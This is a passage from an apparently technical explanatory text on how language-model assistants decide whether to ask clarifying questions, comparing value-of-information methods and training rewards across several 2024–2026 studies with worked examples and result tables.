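In the examples so far, the assistant started with a list of things the user might mean and a probability for each. Real requests don't come with these, but a language model can estimate both because it has learned from text what people usually mean. It can also play a user with any given intent. Dong and colleagues use language models in this way to calculate the value of a question during a conversation, without extra training. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* does the same with a method called REVOIR.

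### From a request to a decision

Suppose a user asks "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" There are several versions of the story, with different actors. The two methods differ in their details, but both follow roughly these steps:

1. Propose intents. The model lists what the user might mean, such as the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or the 1973 television film.
2. Weight them. The model judges how well each intent fits the conversation, which gives probabilities of, say, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.
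3. Generate questions. The model suggests "Which version do you mean?" and "Do you mean the original?"
4. Simulate answers. The model replies to each question as a user with each intent would, and the assistant works out what it would believe after each reply.
5. Score actions. The model judges how well its best answer would serve each intent. If the right actor is worth 1 and the wrong one nothing, naming the 1947 actor now is worth 0.5. It would be worth 1 after the open question and 0.8 after the yes/no question.
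6. Subtract costs. If the open question costs 0.1 and the yes/no question 0.05, their net values are 0.4 and 0.25.
7. Ask or act. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, then updates its belief and repeats the process. Otherwise it acts.

Both methods use one-step lookahead, and even this takes a lot of computation. REVOIR considers five intents and five questions, so it simulates 25 replies each turn, and each reply requires a new belief and a new draft answer. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, a conversation took between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens. A model that decided for itself whether to ask used 2,600.

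### How each step can fail

The model may leave out the user's true intent. Suppose it lists two versions of the film, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, but one user in five means a version that isn't on the list. The assistant estimates the value of an open question at 0.05. Its best guess is right only 76% of the time, so the question is actually worth 0.24. As with Mario's new branch, an open question would reveal the missing intent, but the assistant won't ask if it is too confident in its guess. A designer can reduce this risk by reserving some probability for "something else".

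The weights may not behave like probabilities. In its question-answering tests, REVOIR scores each intent from 0 to 10, where 5 means that the conversation neither supports nor contradicts the intent, and then rescales the scores to add up to 1. Suppose the user's reply strongly supports one of five intents, so that it scores 10 and the other four score 5. The supported intent then gets a probability of only one third, so the assistant may keep asking after the user has made the intent fairly clear.

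*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that samples possible solutions to a task and treats all those that meet the stated requirements as equally likely. It ignores the model's probabilities because they may not match what a particular user wants. If the user asks for a function that searches a list, the solutions might return a position, a yes or no, or every matching position. Equal weights protect against the model's biases, but they also discard good evidence. In the example of the two Sams, equal weights would raise the estimated value of asking from 6 to 10.

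Choosing the question with the highest estimated value also tends to overestimate that value. If five questions are equally good and the estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest estimate will be about 0.06 too high on average. REVOIR takes the best of five questions but drafts only one answer for acting now, so this overestimate favours asking.

Simulated users may also answer better than real ones. REVOIR's instructions for simulating replies describe a "brilliant laconic user" who packs as much relevant information as possible into one short sentence. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave mistaken answers and "I don't know" out of their model. If one user in five gives no useful answer to "Which Sam?", the question is worth 4.8 instead of 6.

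The assistant must then update its belief consistently. Dong and colleagues show the model each imagined reply and ask it for new probabilities, but nothing ensures that these, averaged over the possible replies, equal the old ones. Take "Did you speak to Sam this week?", which had no value in the first section. A "yes" should raise the colleague's probability from 0.8 to 0.95, and a "no" should lower it to 0.70. If the model leaves it at 0.8 after a "no", the estimated value of the question rises from 0 to 1.8. The assistant could avoid this error by applying Bayes' rule to the chance of each reply under each intent, which the method already estimates.

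An assistant will also overvalue questions if it overlooks a good way to act. For example, it could answer the question about Santa by naming the actor in every version. If the extra reading lowers the value of that answer to 0.9, asking which version the user means can add only 0.1. In REVOIR's tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often gave long answers of this kind. When it reasoned before responding, it scored higher by answering directly than with any method that asked questions. But the scoring didn't penalise length, so it may have overstated how useful those answers were.

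The cost estimate can be wrong too. REVOIR assigns zero cost to a message within a word limit, and the cost rises to 1 at twice that limit. In the main tests, the limit was 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. This formula discourages long questions but assigns no cost to interrupting the user five times with short ones.

### Guessing games, flights and shopping

Dong and colleagues tested their method on four tasks. Two were guessing games in which the assistant asked mostly yes/no questions to identify one of 100 animals or one of 15 diseases. The disease cases came from real conversations between doctors and patients. In the third task, the assistant saw five of a user's past flight choices and had to pick the user's favourite from three new flights. In the fourth, it shopped online based on requests that lacked details such as size and colour.

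Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since replaced by newer models. They compared it with assistants that asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, asked until the model chose to stop, or asked until the model's confidence reached 50%, 70% or 90%. The table compares the method with the best alternative in each case. The combined score for the two games equals the total for ten animals and one disease, so the maximum is 20.

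| Task and model | Value of information, cost 0.01 | Best alternative, cost 0.01 | Value of information, cost 0.05 | Best alternative, cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games, GPT-4.1 | 14.14 | 14.40 | 9.07 | 8.30 |
| Games, Gemini | 7.38 | 5.96 | 4.05 | 3.79 |
| Flights, GPT-4.1 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Flights, Gemini | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Shopping, GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
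| Shopping, Gemini | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but they don't list the conditions. In the table, the method falls slightly short in three of twelve. This is a hard test because the best alternative changes from row to row, and a designer would have to find it by trial and error.

The method did worse when questions had a high cost. In a separate test on the games with Gemini, it led the best alternative by 0.34, 0.84 and 1.36 at costs of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. It trailed by 0.90 at a cost of 0.10 and by 0.96 at 0.20, where the best plan was to ask nothing. With correct probabilities, one-step lookahead never asks when it should act, so the model probably overestimated the value of its questions.

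The animal game supports this explanation. An assistant that asked nothing guessed the animal 1% of the time. After one yes/no question, it could name a different animal for each reply, raising its chance of being right to at most 2%. The first question is therefore worth at most 0.01, or 0.02 if "maybe" is a third possible reply. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, an assistant with accurate probabilities and one-step lookahead would never start asking.

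In the sample game that Dong and colleagues print, the model estimated the value of the first question at 0.26. With GPT-4.1, the assistant asked 11.5 questions on average and identified 74% of the animals. Overestimating the value of each question seems to have made up for looking only one question ahead, though Dong and colleagues don't discuss this. Overestimating helps when questions are a small burden on the user and hurts when they are a large one.

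In the sample games, the assistant using the value of information also adjusted to the stakes. In the medical game, it asked 13 questions and got the diagnosis right, while the assistant with a 90% confidence threshold stopped after nine and got it wrong. In the animal game, where less was at stake, the assistant using the value of information stopped after eight questions and the one with the threshold stopped after 17, and both guessed correctly.

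### Answering first and being corrected

An assistant can also learn what the user meant by answering and waiting for a correction. REVOIR's estimate of the value of acting includes this possibility:

value of the first answer + chance of a correction × (value of the next answer − cost of correcting)

In the Santa example, the first answer is right half the time. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, the second answer is always right, and each extra message the user has to write subtracts 0.1. Answering first is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and asking "Which version do you mean?" is worth 0.9. Answering first is better because only half of users have to write a second message, whereas asking makes every user write one.

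Some mistakes also do harm before the user can correct them. The rule for asking from the first section still applies, but the difference in value between a right guess and a wrong one now includes both the correction and this harm. In the Santa example, answering first is better only if the harm is less than 0.1. An email to the wrong client would do far more harm than that.

To save computation, REVOIR sets the chance of a correction to 1 minus the probability of the most likely intent, regardless of the assistant's answer. This is reasonable for an answer that serves only one intent. But if an answer that names every actor is worth 0.9, the formula adds 0.5 × 0.9 for a correction the user has no reason to make, which brings the total to 1.35 even though an answer can be worth at most 1. An assistant using this shortcut may therefore act too readily when one answer could serve several intents.

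The tests of REVOIR used ambiguous factual questions and a user simulator that had access to each question's intended meaning. A language model graded the final answers from 0 to 1. With Llama 3.1 8B, answering immediately scored 0.495 and rewording a reference answer supplied by the researchers scored 0.619, so most of the possible improvement lies between these two scores. In the table, the word limit is how many words the assistant can use in a message without a penalty.

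| How the assistant decides | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions plus corrections, when allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides for itself | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| Asks until it is certain enough | 3.86 | 0.522 | 11.86 | 0.541 |
| Information gain, 100-word limit | 1.96 | 0.526 | 3.63 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, 400-word limit | 9.06 | 0.536 | 10.21 | 0.556 |
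| REVOIR, 100-word limit | 1.94 | 0.537 | 2.24 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, 400-word limit | 5.57 | 0.553 | 3.85 | 0.562 |

The assistant using REVOIR asked fewer questions at every word limit when the user could correct it. At six of the seven limits, its questions and the user's corrections together numbered fewer than the questions it asked when the user couldn't correct it. At the tightest limit, the total rose from 1.94 to 2.24. The other methods all needed more messages from the user when corrections were possible.

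The scores differ much less than the numbers of questions asked. REVOIR at its tightest limit scored 0.042 higher than an immediate answer and used 1.94 questions, a gain of about 0.022 per question. A user who would give up more than 0.022 of answer quality to avoid a question would have been better off with the immediate answer. The highest score without corrections, 0.564, came from sampling 20 responses from the model and choosing among them by vote and then by a judge. That took more than three times as many tokens as the REVOIR setting that used the most.

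Larger models gave similar results. With GPT-5.4 mini, methods that tried to reduce uncertainty scored close to REVOIR when corrections weren't allowed, but used 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When the model itself decided whether to ask, it asked very few questions at reasoning efforts above "low". The researchers suggest that it used the additional reasoning to improve its answer, not to consider whether it had understood the request.

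They also made the simulated user dismiss a fifth of the assistant's questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's model of the user didn't account for such replies, but REVOIR still scored highest with two Llama models when corrections weren't allowed.

Real users may correct mistakes less reliably than the simulator does. Nine people read finished conversations as if they had asked the question. Their verdicts matched the simulator's in 72 of 89 cases, but they accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulator had rejected. In six cases, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. For example, someone who asks who played Santa may not notice that the answer is about a different film. An assistant that relies on users to correct it will therefore leave some mistakes in place.

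### Why information gain rewards useless questions

The information-gain assistant in the table differs from REVOIR only in its reward for acting. It uses log b(θ), the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the intent θ, instead of an estimate of how good the answer would be. The expected reward is then highest when the assistant is certain, and the improvement from asking a question equals the question's information gain.

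At a word limit of 200, this assistant asked 5.3 questions and scored 0.540. At 400 it asked 9.1 and scored 0.536, so the extra questions did not improve its score. When the user could correct mistakes, it needed 10.2 questions and corrections at the higher limit, while REVOIR needed 3.9 and scored slightly higher.

Like the earlier question about speaking to Sam, some of these questions probably reduced uncertainty without improving the answer. Information gain did worse even though the researchers had told the model to merge intents with the same answer, which removed the most obvious useless questions. The scoring of intents may have made the problem worse. A belief that gives one third to the best of five intents and one sixth to each of the others still has 97% of the maximum possible uncertainty, so an assistant that asks questions to reduce uncertainty would still have plenty to ask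 about.

*Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point for language models that send each other instructions. The sender doesn't know which model will receive its message, and different models may misread the same wording. Testing the receiver before choosing a message can help, but even a test that identifies the receiver perfectly has no value if the same message is best for every receiver.

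Their experiments came close to that case. Rewriting messages reduced misreadings by 44%, mostly through a repair that helped every receiver. Testing the receiver in 18.2% of cases then lowered the misreading rate only from 3.84% to 3.79%. Choosing tests by their value did better than choosing them by information gain with the same amount of testing, but little improvement was possible with either method.

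### Household preferences and software tools

When a task depends on many preferences, how the assistant represents its beliefs about them can matter more than its rule for asking. REVOIR's second test used ADAPT, a simulated household in which an assistant makes breakfast for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. One version of REVOIR weighted six complete preference profiles, while another kept a separate probability for each of 16 preferences. Some versions were also given the full profiles of other users as examples.

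The table gives the percentage of preferences that each assistant satisfied. Familiar users are those whose profiles were available as examples or for training.

| Assistant | Familiar users | New users | Questions to new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Model decides for itself | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained policy | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22.4 |
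| REVOIR, whole profiles, no examples | 35.0% | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, whole profiles, with examples | 49.5% | 50.2% | 2.4 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows every preference | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

The best version satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the trained policy, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The comparison is fairer for new users, because for familiar users the examples in REVOIR's prompt included the user's own profile.

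With whole profiles and no examples, REVOIR did no better than a model that decided for itself whether to ask. With the same rule for asking, the share of preferences satisfied was about 16 percentage points higher when the assistant tracked each preference separately. Sixteen yes-or-no preferences can combine in 65,536 ways, so six profiles are unlikely to include one close to the user's.

The assistant probably stopped asking too early, so the low number of questions isn't evidence that it weighed their penalty well. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, so a question was worth asking if it raised the share of preferences satisfied by more than 0.05 percentage points. The assistant stopped after about two questions, with a share 9.5 percentage points below that of the assistant that knew every preference. More questions might not have closed the whole gap, but the model probably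 underestimated the value of asking again, or one-step lookahead failed to capture it.

REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, so it couldn't save a question until it became relevant, unlike the earlier robot, which asked about worms only if it found some. Its developers say that mixing questions with actions would require new ways of estimating the value of information.

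Separate beliefs also suit assistants that act through software tools. A calendar tool might need a date, a time and a room, and its specification defines which values each field can take, so the assistant can take its list of possible intents from the tool instead of inventing one. Dong and colleagues' flight assistant has a similar structure. For each feature of a flight, such as price, it estimates the probability that the user prefers a lower value, prefers a higher one or doesn't mind.

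Suppose the assistant knows the date of a meeting, is 70% sure of the time and, independently, 90% sure of the room. A fully correct booking is worth 10 and any other booking is worth nothing. Booking now is then worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 = 6.3. Asking about the time raises this to 9 and asking about the room raises it to 7, so the questions are worth 2.7 and 0.7. Asking about both in one message is worth 3.7, which is more than their sum of 3.4, as with the date and airport of the London flight.

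Treating the fields as independent can also mislead the assistant. If one room is free only at three o'clock, the user's answer about the room may also determine the time. A user who avoids dairy will probably refuse butter, milk and cream, but an assistant that assigns each a separate probability could ask about all three.

### Giving the model the probabilities

Both REVOIR and Dong et al.'s method use a fixed formula outside the model to decide whether to ask. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) instead puts the probabilities in the prompt and lets the model reason about what to do. The paper's first test is a variant of the Pandora's box problem. Exactly one of several boxes contains a prize worth 1, and the prompt gives the probability that each box contains it. In each turn, the model can check one box or commit to one and end the game. Each check multiplies the final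 reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

The problem is closer to the choice between Mario's branches than to Weitzman's original problem. It differs from the restaurant example mainly because a check reduces the reward by a percentage instead of a fixed amount.

In the main text, Ding and colleagues say that the best policy is to commit if the likeliest box has a probability above γ, and otherwise to check that box. Their appendix gives a different calculation. Let q be the probability of the likeliest box and V′ the value of continuing with the remaining boxes if that one is empty. Committing is worth q, and checking is worth

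γ[q + (1 − q)V′]

Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and γ is 0.55. If the first box is empty, the other two have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Committing to the more likely one is then worth 0.6, and checking it first is worth 0.55, so V′ is 0.6. Checking the first box is worth 0.55 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.44, while committing to it is worth 0.50. Under the rule in the main text, the assistant would check the first box because 0.5 is below 0.55, but committing to it is better.

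The simpler rule compares q with γ as if a check always revealed where the prize is. This is true with two boxes, but with three or more, a failed check can still leave several boxes that might hold the prize, so checking is usually worth less than γ. Committing is always right when q is above γ, but it can also be right when q is lower. Here the other two boxes split the remaining probability 60 to 40, so the model should check only when q is below about 0.42.

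Ding and colleagues graded the models against the correct calculation in the appendix, so the mistake doesn't affect their results. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on 100 problems with three boxes:

| What the model had | Followed the best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither probabilities nor reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| Reasoning only | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities only | 20% | 0.436 |
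| Probabilities and reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Best policy | 100% | 0.649 |

The model needed both reasoning and the probabilities. Without reasoning, it sometimes checked boxes in an arbitrary order. In one example, it first checked a box with a 4% chance of holding the prize, although another had a 68% chance. Without the probabilities, it reasoned as if every box were equally likely to hold the prize. A small model can therefore weigh the value of a check against its cost almost perfectly, if it reasons first and is given the right probabilities.

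### Correcting overconfidence

Outside such puzzles, the assistant has to estimate the numbers. A model's probabilities are calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Dong and colleagues found their models reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diseases, though they checked only the model's top guess. A calibrated probability for the top guess is enough to decide whether to ask a question that removes all doubt, but choosing between questions also depends on the probabilities of the other intents.

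Ding and colleagues tested calibration on factual questions, where Qwen3-8B could answer from memory or first retrieve a document. Deciding whether to retrieve has the same form as deciding whether to ask the user a question. The model should retrieve if γ times its chance of being right with the document is higher than its chance of being right from memory.

The model answered correctly from memory 22.6% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. Ding and colleagues corrected this with isotonic regression, which replaces each stated confidence with the model's accuracy on past questions where it stated similar confidence. The method never ranks a less confident answer above a more confident one. It reduced the average gap to about 3 points.

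The correction can reverse a decision. The model was right 57.8% of the time with a document, so retrieving is worth about 0.29 if γ is 0.5. The model will answer from memory if its estimated chance of being right is 85%, but will retrieve if it uses the corrected estimate of 23%.

Correcting the probabilities had a much smaller effect on the final reward than on calibration. Across 1,000 questions, the reward was 0.293 with the corrected probabilities and 0.283 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The reward was 0.213 when the model always retrieved and 0.226 when it never did.

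Good calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions. A model that gave every answer a 22.6% chance of being correct would be calibrated, but its probabilities wouldn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An assistant that used only the two average accuracies and γ would score about 0.26. The model scored higher than that even with its uncorrected probabilities, so they already contained some information about which answers were right.

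Ding and colleagues also measured how much bad probabilities reduce the reward. In a third test, the model had to read a data file without knowing its format. It could run tests to identify the format, or guess from the file's name and run its code. Each test and each code run reduced the reward. A small separate model estimated the probability of each format from the name. With these estimates, an agent trained on the task earned 0.269. Its reward fell to 0.251 when every format was given equal probability, and much further, to 0.203, when the estimates gave 95% to a wrong format. An agent trained without any estimates earned 0.259.

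To correct an assistant's beliefs about its users in the same way, a designer needs past requests for which the user's intent later became clear. Users' corrections and undone actions can supply some of these. But users don't notice every mistake. In REVOIR's test, readers accepted answers to the wrong question. A designer who counts every uncorrected answer as a success will overestimate how often the assistant understood, and the assistant will then ask too rarely.

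## Training models to ask

Working out the value of a question during a conversation takes many calls to a language model. A developer can do most of this work in advance by training the model to ask a question when it is worth asking. But the usual way of training assistants discourages questions, so researchers have had to change what the training rewards.

### Why ratings of single replies discourage questions

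Companies train assistants partly on people's ratings. An annotator reads a conversation and ranks several possible next replies, and training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. A clarifying question ranks low because it doesn't help the user until the next turn, when the assistant uses the answer.

Half of users who ask who played Santa mean the 1947 film. Suppose annotators give a reply 1 if it names the actor the user had in mind and 0 otherwise. Naming the 1947 actor scores 0.5 on average, and "Which version do you mean?" scores 0. If the annotators could also see the assistant's next reply, the clarifying question would score 1, or 0.9 after subtracting 0.1 for the user's trouble. Training on the first set of scores makes the model guess, although asking is worth 0.4 more. Scoring only the first reply is like setting the discount factor to zero in an assistance game, so that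 only the current step counts.

Annotators could give a sensible question some credit in advance, but they would have to predict what the assistant will do with the answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this difficulty is why models so often settle on one reading of an ambiguous request. They proposed rating a question by what happens after it.

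### Rating a question by the next answer

Zhang, Knox and Choi used factual questions to which several annotators had given different answers, and treated each answer as the one a different user wanted. For each factual question, the model proposed six clarifying questions and one direct answer. A user simulator, a second language model playing the user, replied to each clarifying question on behalf of each user, and the assistant then answered. A clarifying question's score was the share of the k users who got the answer they expected:

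score = (1/k) Σ match(final answer to user i, answer user i expected), summed over i

A direct answer's score was the share of users it satisfied, and ties went to the direct answer. Training then made the higher-scoring reply in each pair more likely relative to the other.

They tested the method on 1,960 factual questions with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained the same models with a standard reward model that judges single replies. Both versions always asked one question, so the comparison measures how useful the questions were. F1 measures how well answers match the expected ones on a scale from 0 to 100. Rating replies by later turns raised F1 by 4.4 to 5.6 points, for example from 30.9 to 36.5 with Llama 3.

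Some of the benefit of asking may have come from the simulated user, which had access to the expected answer. With Llama 2, asking raised the score on unambiguous questions from 25.4 to 38.3, although these had nothing to clarify. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still have given hints that a real user couldn't.

The method taught the models less about when to ask. When a version of Llama 2 could choose between asking and answering, it asked 56% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked equally often but at random. The rule for ties also gives almost no weight to the user's attention. It ranks a clarifying question above a direct answer if the question satisfies one more user in a hundred, even if the other 99 gain nothing.

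### Putting the price in the prompt

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained an assistant whose prompt states the price of a question, α, and the price of a word, β. The reward for a conversation is

R = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × words in the final answer

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and α is the penalty for asking a question. If a question would raise expected accuracy by 15, the assistant should ask it when α is 2 but not when α is 20. The assistant can also answer several readings of the request at once. If that takes ten extra words, with a penalty of 0.7 each, it lowers the reward by 7, which is better than asking when α is 20.

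Two copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, played the user and the assistant. Their training conversations used 1,776 encyclopaedic questions and 3,744 questions about financial reports, with α set to 0, 2 or 20 and β to 0.1, 0.7 or 5. For each combination of request, α and β, the researchers found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all readings of the request. They then trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed that sequence.

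Averaging across readings matters because a lucky guess gets full marks for accuracy and avoids the penalty for asking a question. When the researchers trained on the highest-scoring conversations without averaging, the average reward on ambiguous encyclopaedic questions after one round was −11.5, compared with 2.0 with averaging.

The table shows average rewards over all nine combinations of prices:

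| Assistant | Encyclopaedic, ambiguous | Encyclopaedic, clear | Financial, ambiguous | Financial, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasons about the prices | −20.1 | −5.0 | 33.0 | 52.1 |
| Always answers directly | 1.3 | 26.7 | 42.4 | 56.9 |
| Always asks first | −9.6 | 8.9 | 45.5 | 46.9 |
| Trained only to answer | 3.6 | 31.0 | 13.6 | 41.8 |
| Trained with prices | 6.6 | 31.4 | 54.3 | 65.7 |
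| Best actions in hindsight | 15.8 | 42.1 | 65.2 | 71.0 |

On clear encyclopaedic questions, nearly all of the improvement came from learning to answer in a better format. Learning when to ask helped most clearly on ambiguous financial questions, where the trained assistant did better than assistants that always asked or never asked.

The assistant also asked less often as the penalty for asking, α, rose. On encyclopaedic questions, it asked in 55% of conversations when α was 0, 43% when it was 2 and 18% when it was 20. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had only the instructions, asked more often as α rose, going from 24% to 50%. Gemini 3 Flash went from 34% to 22%.

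At penalties not used in training, the trained assistant's rate of asking was between its rates at the nearest penalties used in training. It therefore adapts to new penalties on average, but it is less reliable on individual requests. When raising α from 0 to 20 changed whether asking was best, the assistant switched correctly 45% of the time on encyclopaedic questions and 62% of the time on financial ones. When the change was in the per-word penalty, it switched correctly only 9% and 14% of the time.

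### Comparing the outcome with and without the user's answer

Berant and colleagues' reward depends on the whole conversation, so a pointless question can share the credit for a correct answer. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, present CIGAsk, a training method that also rewards each question separately:

reward = F1 of the final answer + 0.3 × gain from each question + ambiguity bonus

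gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(correct answer | same conversation without it)

A frozen copy of the model calculates both probabilities. Li and colleagues call the gain "counterfactual information gain", but it measures support for the correct final answer, not certainty about the user's intent.

Suppose a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. If the reply to "Which period are you asking about?" raises the probability of the correct figure from 0.4 to 0.8, the gain is 0.69 and the reward for the question is 0.21. In Li and colleagues' example, an untrained model asked "Could you provide more context?" and the simulated user just repeated the request, so the reward would be almost zero. The gain differs from the value of information, because a question that raises the probability from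 0.6 to 0.9 receives a reward of 0.12 even if the model would have given the correct figure without asking.

The ambiguity bonus depends on whether the training data labels a request as ambiguous. The assistant gets 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request, and gets 0 for answering one directly. If the assistant thinks a request is ambiguous with probability r, the expected bonus is 0.3(2r − 1) for asking and −0.3r for answering. The bonus alone favours asking whenever r is above one third, whatever the stakes.

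Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models separately on three datasets of 7,269 to 19,244 examples, with GPT-4o playing the user. On the financial dataset that Berant and colleagues also used, the 7-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 0.795 out of 1. The same model scored 0.581 when trained only on example conversations, 0.481 when a prompt let it choose whether to ask, and 0.177 when it always had to ask first.

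The trained model asked about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Only about 16% of requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of its questions were about clear requests. The same method applied to Gemma 2 9B produced a model that asked about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones. Its F1 was 0.774, compared with 0.726 for Berant and colleagues' assistant, which also started from Gemma 2 9B. Their score includes conversations in which the penalty for asking was high enough to make asking unwise, so the difference doesn't show that their method is worse.

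### Learning what a question adds for a particular agent

An agent may ignore or misuse the answer it gets. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, therefore estimate the value of a question from what the agent actually achieves:

value of asking about z = expected outcome if the agent asks about z now − expected outcome if it proceeds on its own

The second term includes any questions the agent would later ask unprompted. In the two-Sams example, the value of information is 6, but the value is 0 for an agent that messages the colleague regardless of the user's reply.

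To estimate this difference, Huang and colleagues pause a simulated task and continue it five times with the same hidden goal. The agent proceeds on its own in two continuations, asks a promising question in two, and asks a different question in one. These estimates are noisy because they use so few continuations. If each continuation succeeds half the time, the difference in success rate between the first two pairs has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is much larger than the benefit of most questions. Huang and colleagues therefore train a small network, called a controller, on many of these comparisons, and they use the same results to train the agent.

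The value of asking changes during training, because a better agent uses answers more effectively but may need them less. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the controller while the agent was still learning, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests. After training, the controller considers up to six topics and asks about the one with the highest predicted value, if that value is positive.

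Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on simulated tasks from the benchmarks' training sets and compared the result with 13 alternatives. CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten tests, four of which appear here:

| Method | Travel planning | Judging whether to ask | Airline service | Telecoms service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 65.7 | 23.8 | 20.0 |
| Untrained, estimates the value of asking | 49.2 | 71.9 | 31.7 | 21.2 |
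| Trained on demonstrations | 50.5 | 77.5 | 25.8 | 21.8 |
| Trained on task outcomes | 42.3 | 66.1 | 24.3 | 24.2 |
| CLEAT | 63.7 | 84.0 | 35.0 | 24.9 |

The lead in telecoms is smaller than the variation between runs. The method in the second row is adapted from Dong and colleagues. The model predicts its chance of success if it asks first and if it acts directly, then asks when the first chance exceeds the second by more than a tuned threshold.

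CLEAT did better on all four tests, but its agent had also been trained on the tasks. Without the controller, the trained agent still scored 59.5 on travel planning, so it kept about 10 points of the 14.5-point lead over the untrained agent. A fairer comparison would use the same trained agent for both ways of deciding.

### Choosing rewards for software tasks

Rewarding real outcomes is expensive when tasks are long. To find out whether a set of questions helped a coding agent, a developer might have to run the agent for 30 steps. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, instead reward four properties that a language model can judge without running the agent:

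reward = ¼ × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

Non-redundancy is the share of questions whose answers are not already in the request, diversity is the share that are neither generic nor repetitive, and answerability is the share the user could answer. A set of questions that scores below 0.5 on non-redundancy or diversity gets no reward.

Relevance is the average weight of the kinds of information requested. To set the weights, Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from software bug reports and measured how this affected a coding agent across 700 tasks. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Information about the error got the highest weight, 0.34, and references to outside sources the lowest, 0.065. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order is tentative.

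They trained Qwen3 8B to ask all its questions before a separate coding agent starts work. It first imitated 3,000 examples and then practised on 1,000 further reports. The test used 250 reports from other software projects, with answers taken from the complete reports:

| Who asks | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B after imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
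| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B after full training | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent has the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

The trained model solved only three more tasks than GPT-5, so its main benefit was asking 41% fewer questions. Only 37% of its questions had answers in the full report, so a user would still get about two questions per task that they probably couldn't answer.

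The reward doesn't penalize taking up the user's time, but because it uses averages, it discourages long lists of questions. One new, specific and answerable question about an error scores 0.835. Adding an equally good question about how to reproduce the bug, a category with a weight of 0.143, lowers the score to 0.81, even if the answer would help the agent finish the task.

### How a bad reward leads to bad questions

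Li and colleagues removed parts of their reward to see how the model's questions would change:

| Reward | F1 | F1 after asking | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% |
| No ambiguity bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17% | 4% |
| No gain from each question | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% | 17% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 9% | 4% |

Without the ambiguity bonus, the model asked too few questions. It had never asked any in the tests before this stage of training, and a reward for useful questions has no effect in conversations that contain none. The bonus adds an incentive to start asking.

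When the reward left out the gain from each question, the model still asked often, but its questions were less useful. The effect was stronger in the 3-billion-parameter version, which asked about as often as before but scored close to zero on its answers after asking, because the ambiguity bonus is the same for a vague question as for a precise one.

Rewarding a model for questions that look good can make it ask too many. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. They rewarded one version according to a language model's rating of each question. They rewarded a second version according to how much the exchange raised the log-probability of the user's true goal, so asking nothing scored 0 and a distracting question could score below 0. Without any questions,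 the agent completed 15.4% of tasks. With the first version, which asked 2.9 questions per task, it completed 13.2%. With the second, which asked 1.3, it completed 17.8%.
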